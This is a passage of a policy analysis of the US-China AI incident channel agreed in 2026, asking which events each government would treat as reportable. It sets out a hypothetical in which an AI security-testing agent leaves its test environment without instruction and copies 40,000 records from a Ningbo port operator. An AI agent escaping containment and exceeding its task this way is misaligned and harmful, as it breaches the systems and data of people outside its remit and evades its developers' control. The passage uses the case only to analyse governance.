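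Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's report mentions a separate round of the AI dialogue in November, so it is unclear whether officials also held one. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief summary by a news aggregator, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't explain what they are. It adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. The Shenzhen meeting therefore produced a principle that one side has described in several ways, but no published rules for the incident channel.

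### Would this incident be reported?

Bessent has said that either government should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. On 11 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as planned. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither has published a definition of an incident, so anyone testing whether a hypothetical event would qualify has to rely on less precise statements.

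Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for security flaws. The agent leaves its test environment, enters the computers of a port operator in Ningbo and copies 40,000 customer records. Nobody told it to do this. The company notices after six hours and stops it, and nobody is hurt.

American officials would only have to decide whether the event is serious, since it clearly involves an American model. They might reasonably decide that it isn't, because the company ended it within hours and the damage was limited. Bessent's earlier concern about non-state actors doesn't apply, since no criminal obtained the model. Huxiu describes the possible threshold as a "serious national security threat" and notes that the two sides haven't settled who would decide whether an event meets it. Officials in Beijing might see stolen port records as such a threat, while officials in Washington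 might see them as a customer service problem.

By contrast, Yuyuan Tantian's post treats a model that escapes or gets out of control as something both governments need to know about immediately. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the dialogue, also lists leaks of personal data among the risks of AI. Neither text is a government definition, but a Chinese official who shared these views would expect a call in cases where an American official might see no reason to make one.

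The answer changes with the details of the event.

| Event | Reportable by American statements? | Reportable by Chinese statements? |
|---|---|---|
| An American agent escapes a test and copies a Chinese port's records | Possibly, if officials consider it serious | Probably, as a model that escaped |
| Criminals download a Chinese open model and use it to attack American banks | Probably, given Bessent's concern about non-state actors | Possibly, as malicious misuse |
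| Someone uses an American model to make a fake video that causes unrest in a Chinese city | Probably not | Possibly, as disinformation |

In the bank attack, the open model's Chinese developer may not know what criminals are doing with it once they have downloaded and changed it. Beijing could say it had nothing to report, while Washington might regard the model as Chinese and the lack of a report as concealment.

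An honest government can look dishonest when its threshold for reporting AI incidents differs from another government's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models cause 50 unexpected events in a year. The United States considers 20 of them serious and China would consider 25 serious, but only 10 are on both lists. The United States alerts China to its 20. China regards 10 of these as unimportant and later learns from the press about 15 other events that it thinks the United States should have reported. It may conclude that the United States hid them, even though the Americans followed their own rule.

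A reported near miss shows how hard the choice can be. According to Huxiu's summary of a CNN report, American military analysts used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding operation when a senior analyst noticed the error, and officials called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the matter.

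Huxiu suggests that this incident led to the channel, pointing out that CNN published its report two days before the New York talks. The timing is weak evidence, because neither government has connected the two, as Huxiu concedes, and the leaders had already agreed to an AI dialogue in May. But the incident is a useful test of the channel's scope, because the error could have started a fight between two nuclear powers even though the model didn't escape and no criminals were involved. Few militaries would want to tell a rival that they had almost boarded its ship by mistake. A planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries might suit such a case better than a channel run by economic officials.

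The governments could find out how much they disagree without first agreeing on a definition. Each could mark which of the same 20 invented events it would report and which it would expect to hear about, and they could then compare answers. Xiao has similarly proposed joint or parallel exercises and a dialogue on terminology. Comparing answers this way wouldn't require either side to reveal how its models work, and it would produce a list of disagreements that negotiators could settle one at a time.

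### Whose priorities the wider bodies carry

A channel between two governments excludes other countries. If the agent in the example had entered a bank in Barbados instead of a Chinese port, nothing in the agreement would require anyone to call the Barbadian government. Chinese experts differ on how much this matters. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the world to an effective framework. Cai says that AI governance must not become a closed club and has to include the Global South. Both views could be right if the two powers started the work and then let other countries change it.

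The UN General Assembly created two broader bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested groups. The Assembly limited both to non-military AI, so neither is a place to negotiate Pakistan's demand for a ban on certain autonomous weapons.

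The panel's experts come from many countries, which should help them notice research that an American or European team might miss. But they can only summarise research that exists, so even a perfectly balanced panel would have far more evidence about chatbots in English than about welfare algorithms in sub-Saharan Africa. The panel could at least report where evidence is missing.

Participants in the Global Dialogue raise a wider range of priorities, including civil society's calls for a moratorium on high-risk systems and for tests in more languages. Raising these demands there doesn't commit any government to them, so the dialogue is more useful for learning what people want than for predicting which rules governments will adopt.

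China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. Beijing has presented the organisation largely as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to coordinate rules and standards. This fits what Bangladesh asked for at the UN, but fits less well with many civil society groups' wish to limit the power of both American and Chinese companies. A government may also join for cheaper computing power without sharing China's views on political content, so a comparison shouldn't treat membership as agreement with Chinese policy.

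China also says it wants the UN to play the central role. In September, a foreign ministry spokesperson called for this and, in the same statement, offered to continue talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). China can consistently support the UN while leading a separate organisation, and doing both gives Beijing a choice of where to pursue each proposal.

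The United States has chosen smaller groups. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A few days earlier, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokesperson replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Pakistan, which has warned against "gatekeeping", might object just as much to an exclusive agreement between Washington and Beijing.

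### Misreading or opposed interests

Governments can understand each other perfectly and still disagree, most clearly over chips. Better translation wouldn't settle that dispute, because Beijing wants advanced chips and Washington doesn't want it to have them. Greer had said that export controls weren't on the agenda for the AI talks. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent then told CNBC that American labs needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

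Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is similar. In September he said he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is a reason to avoid constraints regardless of what China means by safety. The chip dispute hasn't stopped all cooperation, however. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip restrictions as a test of the improved relationship, but Xi still called for coordination on AI risks three days after Washington announced them.

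One way to separate the two explanations is to ask what would have happened if each side had read the other correctly.

| Case | Likely result of a correct reading | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A better agenda, but no deal on chips | Mainly opposed interests |
| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | Much the same agreement | Shared interest, helped by loose wording |
| Two names for the 2026 dialogue | Much the same agreement | Harmless ambiguity so far |
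| Incident channel | Fewer missed alerts and false accusations | Undefined terms, if both sides want to share |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Unclear without a joint text | Either |
| Global AI rules | Continued American opposition | Opposed interests |

Opposed interests explain the largest failures better than misreading does. None of these cases shows that a gap in a governance comparison caused talks to fail. There is stronger evidence that misreading causes smaller losses, such as a wasted meeting in Geneva or an alert that one side expects and the other doesn't send.

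The two causes can also look alike from outside. A government that doesn't want to report an incident can claim that it understood "serious" differently, and that excuse is hard to disprove if the agreement doesn't define the term. A clear definition would help even if the real problem is a lack of goodwill, because it would show who was breaking the agreement.

Vague wording can still help negotiators. If Biden and Xi had insisted on first settling every use of AI in nuclear command, they might have said nothing. A vague principle gives both governments something to defend at home and a reason to keep meeting. But ambiguity is much riskier in the rules for an incident channel than in a statement of principle, because an official who learns of an incident in the middle of the night has to decide whether to send a warning and can't wait until the next summit to find out what "serious" means.

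Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If their governments publish a shared definition of a serious incident, officials will be less likely to misunderstand each other. If the governments then keep quiet about events that clearly meet the definition, the reason is more likely to be opposed interests than misunderstanding.
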